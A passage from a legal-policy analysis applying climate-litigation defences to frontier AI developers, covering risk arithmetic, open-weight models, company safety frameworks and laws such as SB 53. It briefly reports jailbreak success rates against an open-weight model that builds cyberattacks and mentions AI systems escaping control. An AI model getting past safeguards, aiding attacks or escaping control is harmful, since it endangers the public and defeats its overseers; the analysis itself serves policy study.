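The argument that others will not act failed whenever a defendant raised it in these cases. The small-share argument usually failed too, but it helped defendants in Australia, where the claimants had to prove damage, and in one American case about the right to sue. The substitution argument was most successful where judges asked what an order would achieve or could only check an official's reasoning. Walker-Crawford and colleagues see an ethical disagreement behind these disputes. Claimants tend to speak of a duty not to cause foreseeable harm, whatever third parties do, while defendants ask whether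 one company's action would lower total emissions.

Judges who rejected the defence gave five main reasons. They said that every contribution adds to the harm, that the defence would let every contributor escape liability, that others would make up for only part of a defendant's cuts and even this needs proof, that an outside benchmark can set each contributor's share, and that science has established the harm. They developed these reasons for greenhouse gases, and some apply to AI better than others.

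### Does one developer's restraint lower the total risk?

Warming rises with the running total of emissions, so each tonne does a little damage. An AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and a developer contributes by making it more likely.

Suppose several developers each run some risk of causing a catastrophe over the next few years, and a failure at one makes a failure at another no more likely. The world escapes only if all of them avoid it. If their risks are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the total risk is

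1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If five developers each have a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. If one of them halves its risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to 8.7 per cent. Cutting its own risk by one percentage point therefore cuts the world's by 0.92 points, or about 92 per cent as much. The other 8 per cent is lost because another developer might have caused the catastrophe anyway.

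The argument that others will not act therefore has more force for AI than for carbon. If the other four developers each ran a 20 per cent risk, the same cut would lower the total only from 59.86 to 59.45 per cent, which is about 41 per cent of the developer's own reduction. A careful developer reduces the total risk by less when its rivals are reckless, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming whatever other emitters do. But the benefit would disappear only if the others were certain to cause a catastrophe.

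The calculation gives little support to the small-share argument. In a catastrophe that would kill a million people, cutting the risk by 0.92 percentage points would save 9,200 lives on average, and even the cut of 0.41 points would save 4,100. The Dutch case, by contrast, concerned hundred-thousandths of a degree of warming. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and none could plausibly claim that its share of the risk is too small to measure.

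Economists often describe such risks in terms that make them look like a carbon budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing developers whose failures would harm all of them. It uses hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time and across developers, as tonnes of carbon do. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.

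This reasoning assumes that the risks are independent, but developers who use similar methods may fail for the same reason. Suppose all five rely on one training technique, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would make all their systems fail. The total risk is then 2 per cent, and it stays at 2 per cent if one developer drops the technique and the others keep it. Like a single factory owner in the example of the river with ten factories, one developer cannot prevent the harm by stopping alone. A court could still hold each developer responsible under the NESS test, since each failure would be enough by itself, but it could not say that one developer's restraint had made anyone safer. It would do more good by ordering the developer to look for the flaw and tell the others about it.

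The calculation also changes if one release can expose everyone to harm. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that there is no practical way to withdraw such a model if somebody later finds it dangerous. A criminal can then choose whichever model refuses the least. If one developer's model will help him, stricter rules at the others will not stop him.

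The courts' statement that every contribution matters is most convincing where a developer might lose control of its own system. It is less convincing for misuse by the public, because people who want to misuse AI can choose which developer's system to use.

### An excuse that every developer could use

The Dutch Supreme Court also rejected the defence because every country could have used it. This reason doesn't depend on climate physics, so it holds for AI developers too. If each of five developers can excuse itself by pointing to the other four, none of them has to do anything, whether their risks are independent or share a cause.

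The courts' argument about evasion requires a duty, because without one there is nothing to evade. The Dutch judges had found the State's duty in the human rights convention before they considered its defences, and the mills and dye works in the river cases already had obligations to the landowners downstream. A claimant suing an AI developer would also have to establish a duty first. One model is the Hague Court of Appeal's requirement that a company like Shell contribute significantly to a serious danger and have the power to help reduce it. A leading AI developer would probably meet both conditions if the judges accepted that the danger was serious.

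The duty can reduce the total risk without binding every contributor. If the courts make only three of the five developers halve their risk, and the other two change nothing, the total falls from 9.6 to 6.8 per cent. If all five had to comply, it would fall to 4.9 per cent. A developer that complains of being singled out has a point about fairness, and perhaps about competition, but the order still achieves more than half the risk reduction of a universal rule.

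If the developers' risks share a cause, a ruling that binds three developers may be no better than one that binds none. The court would then need reasoning like the International Court of Justice's on Serbia and Srebrenica, which relied on a treaty duty to help prevent genocide. AI developers have no equivalent duty to one another or to the public.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. If they are right, no government could excuse itself by pointing to laxer rules abroad. The duty would affect companies only through the laws their governments passed.

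The evasion argument explains why the excuse would make a bad general rule, but not what an order against one developer would achieve. In a US federal court, or a Dutch court applying the rule that defeated the claim about Shell's Scope 3 emissions, the claimant would also have to prove what the order would achieve.

### When users move to a riskier rival

Suppose an AI service has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious disaster over a million hours of use. The developer adds safeguards that reduce this to 1 per cent. Some customers find the safeguards annoying and move to a rival whose service has a 4 per cent chance over the same amount of use.

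If a fraction *f* of the use moves to the rival, the average risk becomes (1 − *f*) × 1 per cent + *f* × 4 per cent, or 1 + 3*f* per cent. When *f* is one third, the average is 2 per cent and the safeguards bring no net benefit. When *f* is 40 per cent, the average is 2.2 per cent and the safeguards have increased the average risk. The break-even point depends on how dangerous the rival is.

| Rival's risk for the same use | Share of use that can move before the gain vanishes |
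|---|---|
| 2 per cent | All of it |
| 4 per cent | One third |
| 10 per cent | One ninth |

In the oil cases, a court could reject the substitution argument by finding that competitors would replace only part of the missing fuel. One barrel does about as much damage as another, so total damage still falls if only part of the fuel is replaced. With AI, even partial replacement may cancel the benefit if the competing systems are more harmful, as can happen when power stations burn coal in place of gas. A developer could therefore admit that most of its customers would stay and still argue that its safeguards would increase harm overall.

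But it would need evidence of how much use would move to the rival and how much riskier the rival is. The overall share of users who leave can also mislead. Most customers never ask for anything that a safeguard would block, so they have little reason to leave, but somebody planning a cyberattack has a strong one. Even if only 1 per cent of users left, they might include nearly everyone the safeguards were meant to stop. A court would have to consider who would leave as well as how many.

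Open-weight models make this a practical problem. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI had found a similar problem in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

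### How quickly rivals catch up

A rival can replace a developer's model only if its own is good enough. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and looks back to the day a closed model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI tracks a broad index of ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its separate results for cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute also looked at cybersecurity, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

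| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average from January 2026 | General | The best available at the time | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

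The real lag may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Some of the cybersecurity scores also come from only a few tests. Still, all the measurements show that open-weight developers catch up in months rather than years.

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI equates eight points with about four months, so three points would be roughly six weeks. If one of these companies withdrew its best model, most of its customers could find a similar one the same day. But the replacements would come from large companies that might owe the same duty, and a court should hesitate to refuse an order against one company on the ground that the others might break the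 law. The same reasoning applied to Shell's large competitors.

These figures measure what models can do rather than how many people would switch, so none of them gives the fraction *f*. A developer knows far more about its customers than a claimant does, which is a good reason to make the developer prove substitution if it relies on that argument. On the evidence so far, a developer could probably show that open-weight models would soon offer criminals much of what it refused them. It would struggle to show that those models would immediately replace its most advanced system. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

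A delay of several months before a substitute arrives can also be more valuable for AI than for oil. If another producer supplies a withheld barrel six months later, the climate gains almost nothing, but people can use a delay in AI to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a substitute, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months later. Its arrival did not undo the repairs they had already made.

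Delay may also help developers make their own systems safer. Gan models a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research, which takes competing developers 18 months. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe during this period is 75 per cent, and slowing everyone down by a month would lower it to about 73 per cent. These figures are based on assumptions for a worked scenario and are not forecasts, and the benefit depends on safety researchers using the extra month well.

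The same model is relevant to whether rivals would take a cautious developer's place. When one developer slows to the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals also slow down, though by less, because they have less reason to hurry. The industry therefore gets part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan warns that this result depends on how the commercial prize is divided, and that rivals may not slow down. The model gives some theoretical support to the German Constitutional Court's hope that restraint would encourage others, but hardly enough to prove what one order would do.

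### Measuring each model against the last one

AI companies have their own version of the substitution argument, which they call marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that a new model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It also acknowledges that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

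Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models is a sound way to estimate the effect of one release, but it becomes dangerous when every company does it. Suppose the riskiest model available has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each new release is a tenth riskier than the one before. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 per cent, although each company could truthfully say it had added very little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect, in which the total rises without anyone noticing.

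The Norwegian Supreme Court faced the same problem with oil fields, and required ministers to consider the combined emissions from all the fields. A judge could similarly ask an AI developer for its model's total risk as well as its marginal risk, though someone would first have to find a reliable way to measure total risk.

### What could fix an AI developer's share?

The Dutch courts could order a 25 per cent cut because scientists had worked out a range for how far emissions needed to fall, and governments had repeatedly endorsed it. For AI, a court would need an acceptable level of total risk and a rule for dividing that risk among developers.

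If the world would tolerate a 1 per cent risk in total, each of five equal developers could run a risk of about 0.2 per cent. But nobody has agreed on a total, or on whether a newcomer should be allowed as much risk as an established company, and no one can yet measure a developer's risk well enough to tell 0.2 per cent from 2 per cent.

Other industries have set limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. A threshold might be a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, but that does not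 measure how likely an attack is or define how much risk would be too much.

A court might look for common ground in what companies and governments have promised. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the companies' frameworks define risk levels and thresholds differently. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan says provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The Paris Call, a declaration by six countries and ten companies in November 2026, sets no common risk limits either.

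These promises would help a claimant show that the industry accepts the need for limits, but they would not provide a figure for those limits. Milieudefensie lost partly because its figures for oil and gas varied so widely, and a claimant against an AI developer would not have even a range of figures.

Legislators could create a benchmark. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan reports that in the group's own example, the system lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Few people would call 40 per cent acceptable, but the cap would at least give judges a limit to enforce.

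Where there is no agreed figure for a court to apply, the most useful precedents are those in which courts did not need a percentage. The European Court of Human Rights found Switzerland in breach because it had no adequate plan, and the Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to complete its plan without choosing a target. The *Finch* judgment required a full assessment before a decision. Similarly, a court could ask whether an AI developer had assessed its risks, set a limit and kept to it. It could also find a developer that had done nothing in breach. Such orders would not guarantee safety, since a company could write an excellent plan around a limit that was far too high.

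### How well do scientists understand the danger?

In most of the main climate cases, the defendants accepted the IPCC's account of warming. The highest estimate in the IPCC's likely range for the warming effect of carbon dioxide is a little over twice the lowest. Scientists can check such estimates against more than a century of measurements.

Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes against which to check estimates of the risk, and the estimates differ widely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the risk of a catastrophe is 75 per cent within 18 months of research at full speed, and he also works through a case at 25 per cent. These figures concern different events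 over different periods, so a court could not simply average them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that scientists have not agreed on a probability but generally accept that it is above zero.

The evidence for some indirect dangers is firmer. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that already documented effects of AI, such as its influence on the information people receive, could make other disasters more likely. An arms race over AI, for instance, might raise the chance of a war between major powers. Such harm is less speculative, but the chain of causation is longer because governments would have to make the fatal decisions. The German Federal Court of Justice refused to hold BMW responsible for restrictions that parliament might impose, and an AI developer would have an even stronger argument that it is not responsible for a government's decision to go to war.

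The usual reply to scientific doubt is the precautionary principle, which holds that action need not wait for certainty. Druzin and colleagues consider it a general principle of international law and apply it to AI, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact meaning. The principle did not help Milieudefensie against Shell, where the only doubt was about the size of the emissions cut. It was meant for cases like AI, where the danger itself is in doubt.

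The precautionary principle gives a judge a reason to recognise a duty before the science is settled, but it does not determine how much precaution is enough. It also does not always favour restraint. Slower development could delay medical treatments, and if one careful company held back alone, a less careful one might take the lead. A developer could call that change of lead the greater danger, but it would be making the substitution argument again and should have to support it with evidence.

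### When one developer could cause the whole harm

The drop-in-the-ocean defence is in one respect weaker for an AI developer than for any oil company. A single developer might cause an entire AI catastrophe, for example by losing control of one powerful system, whereas no emitter could cause dangerous climate change alone. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a harmful system can have a rapid, global and sometimes irreversible impact.

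Such a developer is more like the owner of a cracked dam above a town than one of ten factories on a river. Other dams in the valley may be cracked too, but that is a weak excuse. Courts developed partial responsibility for harms that nobody causes alone. They don't need it if one dam floods the town, because they can identify the owner with the ordinary but-for test. The developer might reply that a rival's system would have caused the same catastrophe a few months later. That could affect how a court calculates the loss, but the developer's system would still have done the damage.

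The difficulty with suing over extinction risk from AI is that the lawsuit would have to come before the harm. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 specialists, pointed out that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that might cause human extinction, and that if it did, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The threat of damages therefore cannot deter them, so a claimant would have to ask a court to prevent the disaster.

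A preventive claim raises the question of probability again. In the RWE case, the Hamm court thought a 1 per cent chance of flooding over 30 years was too low to count as an imminent threat, and it said the same of anything up to 5 per cent. One developer's 2 per cent risk would fail that test. The combined 9.6 per cent risk from all five might pass it, but the claimant would then be suing one contributor among several and would face the drop-in-the-ocean defence again. In Massachusetts v EPA, the US Supreme Court was more generous to claimants, quoting with approval the view that a more drastic injury requires a smaller increase in probability. But it was deciding only who may sue, so a claimant would still have to identify a law that the developer had broken.

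## How AI developers invoke their rivals, and where the law could test it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, and each policy allows the company to do less because of what its rivals do. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer may use its rivals' conduct to justify doing less. The question could arise under several existing laws, some of which are more open to the argument than others.

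### What the companies have written

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

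The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was replacing the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. As of early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments are to maintain its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For more advanced systems, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but it says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit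 to following them unilaterally". The previous policy had presented some of them as commitments that Anthropic would keep alone, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines as models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

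| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Its rivals are close, and all of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety measures, and to delay if necessary |
| Its rivals are close, and at least one cannot make such an argument | No promised delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

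The promise to delay is therefore weakest when a close rival is careless. A government with a similar climate policy would commit to cutting emissions only if every other large emitter was already doing so.

Anthropic also restricts its use of the marginal-risk argument. If the company relies on the argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the independent trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its addition is small, which partly addresses the "boiling frog" problem of many small increases.

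Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, covers Google DeepMind's models. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also consider a model adequately protected against theft if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere.

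Google does not list other companies' models among the factors for deciding whether to release systems that might escape control or automate AI research. Leaving them out makes sense here, because a rival's weak safeguards do not make Google's own system less likely to escape.

| Clause | What can trigger it | Main check on its use | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adjusting requirements | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Others will not act, with a substitution test attached |
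| Anthropic, delay | Anthropic has no clear lead and some rivals lack strong safety measures | None that obliges it to delay | Others will not act, and substitution |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | Other developers' models already pose a high risk | Published analysis and approval by the board and trust | Substitution |
| Google, misuse | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google's own judgement of the remaining risk | Substitution |
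| Google, security | Similar models are no better protected | Google's own judgement of what is adequate | Others will not act |

None of the clauses depends on the small-share argument. OpenAI's third condition comes nearest to what courts have demanded in climate cases, because it requires an estimate of the effect on total risk as well as a careless rival. But OpenAI would make that estimate itself. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google's policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

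### The case for a careful developer staying in

The companies' best argument is that if a careful developer withdraws, less careful ones may take its place. Anthropic's policy describes a scenario in which one company pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong protections. The less careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This argument is stronger than ordinary substitution because, if it is right, withdrawal would increase the danger rather than leave it unchanged.

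Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar case for the company's existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a careful company can spread good practice by publishing its safety techniques and attracting staff who care about them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

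The argument depends partly on how a careful developer affects its rivals' risk. Suppose four careless developers each have an independent 4 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful developer has a 2 per cent risk. The careful developer's research and example may reduce the others' risk, but competition from it may also make them hurry.

| What the careful developer does | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
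|---|---|---|
| It withdraws | 4 per cent | 15.1 per cent |
| It stays, and its influence makes rivals safer | 3 per cent | 13.2 per cent |
| It stays, but competition cancels part of that benefit | 3.6 per cent | 15.4 per cent |

Staying helps in the second row and does slight harm in the third. Nobody has measured which row is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the bargain is a good one, because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even the best current standards are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence others without being in first place, which weakens the case for staying level with the leader.

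The argument may justify developing advanced models, but it does not show that a company must release them to everyone or drop a particular safeguard. For example, OpenAI has introduced monitoring that, according to Constantin, adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed and is compulsory for its most capable training runs. A run that would have cost $100 million in computing would now cost about $120 million. This is a real disadvantage against a rival that skips the monitoring, but OpenAI has accepted it and continues to develop advanced models.

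On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's pause covers release, and Amodei still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. The pause is too recent to show whether rivals will take the customers, but it makes it harder for any leading developer to claim that holding a model back is commercially impossible.

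### How far the demand for proof answers the companies

In *Urgenda* and in the cases about American coal leases and the Rocky Hill mine, judges refused to assume without evidence that others would replace whatever the defendant gave up. An AI developer in the same position would need evidence about a particular rival and the dangerous users who would move to it. A general claim that somebody will build the technology anyway would fail. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which careless companies overtake a careful one that has paused, "has not yet arisen".

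AI developers may not always be able to supply this proof, however. An oil company can study a world market with published prices, but AI developers keep their strongest models and many of their safeguards secret. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which of its own scenarios applies. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer would therefore defeat the argument in some cases where it was true. That may still be the better rule, but the result would reflect missing evidence as much as the actual risk.

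Evidence about substitution could also be out of date before a court heard it. Milieudefensie sued Shell in 2019 and still has no final judgment, whereas a rival AI model can catch up within months. A judge could order a safeguard for a limited period and review it as the market changed.

Finally, which side must supply the evidence about rivals depends on the law that the claimant or regulator uses. In the Shell appeal, the claimant had to show what an order would achieve, and it failed to show that stopping Shell's resale of fuel would reduce emissions.

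### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm from those models, which it calls systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

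Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a provider must set criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" meet them. This wording focuses on the provider's own model, and the chapter has no clause like OpenAI's that lets a provider relax its safeguards because a rival has released something dangerous.

The Code does allow one kind of comparison. A provider can do less testing, for example by going without outside evaluators, if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. But the provider must know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. By contrast, Google's clause on misuse counts a rival's lack of safeguards in favour of release.

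The Code lets providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a provider could still try to include the availability of similar models. The AI Office could object that this measures the state of the market, not the risk from the model. It could also cite the Code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the evaluation group METR (2025) takes to mean that developers should meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, a rival's safeguards can raise the standard a provider must meet but cannot lower it.

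The closest climate judgment is the one against TotalEnergies, which required the company to plan for the risks it contributed to but let it choose its own measures. The judgment would not bind the Commission or the EU judges who would hear any appeal against a fine, because it comes from a French court of first instance and applies a French statute. It is also under appeal. It could still help persuade the Commission and the judges that each contributor to a shared risk should include that risk in its plan. It would help less with substitution, which the Paris court did not address.

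### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer need not be the only cause, but "materially" leaves room for it to argue that its share was too small to count, much as the *de minimis* rule does in tort law.

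The definition also contains a limited version of the substitution argument. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that AI developers train. A company can therefore disregard the risk of its model repeating a passage from a chemistry textbook, but it cannot disregard a risk just because a competitor's model would give the same answer.

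The Act nevertheless sets no limit on risk. It mainly holds companies to what they have published, so a company could write the excuse into its framework and make it part of the standard. Suppose a company promises a safeguard "unless a competitor releases a similar model without one". If a competitor does, the company can drop the safeguard and still follow its framework. The attorney general could challenge a false claim that the condition had been met, but would have more trouble challenging the condition itself. If the company changed its framework instead, it would have to publish the change and give its reasons.

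It also matters which document contains the clause, because a company could face penalties for breaking a framework it wrote to meet legal requirements while remaining free to revise a voluntary one. OpenAI has a separate governance framework for SB 53 and the EU rules. Anthropic says that where legal requirements differ from its policy, it addresses them in separate documents.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could have argued that a risk was not unreasonable if rivals already imposed it on everybody. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB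 53, it creates no general excuse based on rivals' conduct, but it does not stop a company from writing one into its own policy.

*Finch* is the nearest climate precedent for these laws, because the UK Supreme Court required the authority to document the emissions before deciding but set no limit on them. It would only be an illustration in an American court. A Californian judge interpreting "contribute" would give more weight to *Massachusetts v EPA*, where the US Supreme Court refused to disregard a small step towards solving a large problem. Even that judgment would be only persuasive authority, since it concerned the right to sue in federal court and a different statute.

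### Negligence and product liability

Someone injured by an AI system could sue its developer in tort without waiting for a regulator. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer might answer that its rivals took no more care than it did.

American judges have long treated the argument that others in the industry do the same as evidence, not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that dropped a cheap and effective safeguard because others lacked it would face the same objection.

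Causation is harder, and the analysis depends on how many models were involved. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to attack a hospital. The hospital sues the company for removing a safeguard that would have stopped him. Under the but-for test, the court asks what would have happened if the safeguard had stayed in place. The company replies that he would have used a rival's model.

This brings the substitution argument into the test for causation, and the result can be all or nothing. Civil courts usually decide such facts on the balance of probabilities, so the hospital may recover nothing if there was a 60 per cent chance that the criminal would have switched and succeeded, but its whole loss if the chance was 40 per cent. A small change in the evidence about what the criminal would have done could therefore decide a very large claim.

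The hospital can fairly reply that the attacker used the defendant's model, not the rival's. Under the NESS test, the defendant's model was a necessary part of the conditions that actually produced the harm, even if the attacker could have used another model instead. Similarly, a person who sells a gun to an obviously violent customer has a poor excuse if he says that the shop next door would have sold the customer one. But not every court has adopted the NESS test, and judges who apply the but-for test strictly may reach the opposite result.

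If the attacker used several models, the court may not know which one mattered. California's Supreme Court faced a simple version of this problem in *Summers v Tice* (1948), where two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible, and held both liable when neither could. That rule works for two developers who were both careless and are both in court, but it would be unfair to a developer whose safeguards had been sound.

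The market-share approach from *Sindell* suits AI less well. The manufacturers in that case sold the same drug from the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm. AI models differ greatly, so one with 40 per cent of users and strong safeguards may have given criminals less help than one with 2 per cent and none. However, claimants may not need this approximation, because companies that run models on their own computers can keep records of what each user asked. A developer has no such records when a criminal runs its open-weight model at home.

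A court could also divide the damages. Amodei favours apportioning responsibility by fault and argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from liability. If a jury put 70 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on one developer and 10 per cent on another, the developers would owe $20 million and $10 million of a $100 million loss. This would give a careful developer some protection from paying for a careless rival, but the hospital would probably never collect the attacker's share. Some legal systems avoid this by letting the victim recover everything from any one responsible party.

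A victim can win a product liability claim without proving carelessness, but the product must be defective. The EU has updated its rules to cover software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies responsible for the same damage will be jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. A defendant also cannot pay the victim less just because someone else's conduct contributed to the damage. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but only after the harm has happened, so they would not help a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe.

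The closest climate analogy for harm with several contributors is the Hamm court's judgment in the RWE case, which compared the defendant's emissions with those of other emitters instead of the world total. The court's remarks on liability bind no other court. A German judge might find them persuasive, but in California they would be only an illustration. The Australian ruling in *Pabai* could hurt claimants, because the judge counted only the extra emissions caused by the alleged breach. An AI developer could likewise ask a court to consider only the risk added by the missing safeguard, rather than all the risk its model creates.

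### Governments' duty to protect life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin and colleagues, bases governments' duty to regulate AI on the right to life and the precautionary principle. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives from serious dangers, including those created by private companies. Climate litigation shows that this duty can cover a global danger with many contributors.

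The argument works well against the excuse that other states will not regulate. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that excuse in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Under the court's real-prospect test, a government that could make its own AI companies safer would find it hard to justify doing nothing. Even a country without a leading developer may have some influence. The Netherlands, for example, controls export licences for ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

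The analogy is weakest on the size and nature of the danger. Switzerland accepted the science of climate change, whereas estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In earlier cases on the right to life, the European court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". A low probability of extinction at an unknown date may not qualify. In the Swiss case, the court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

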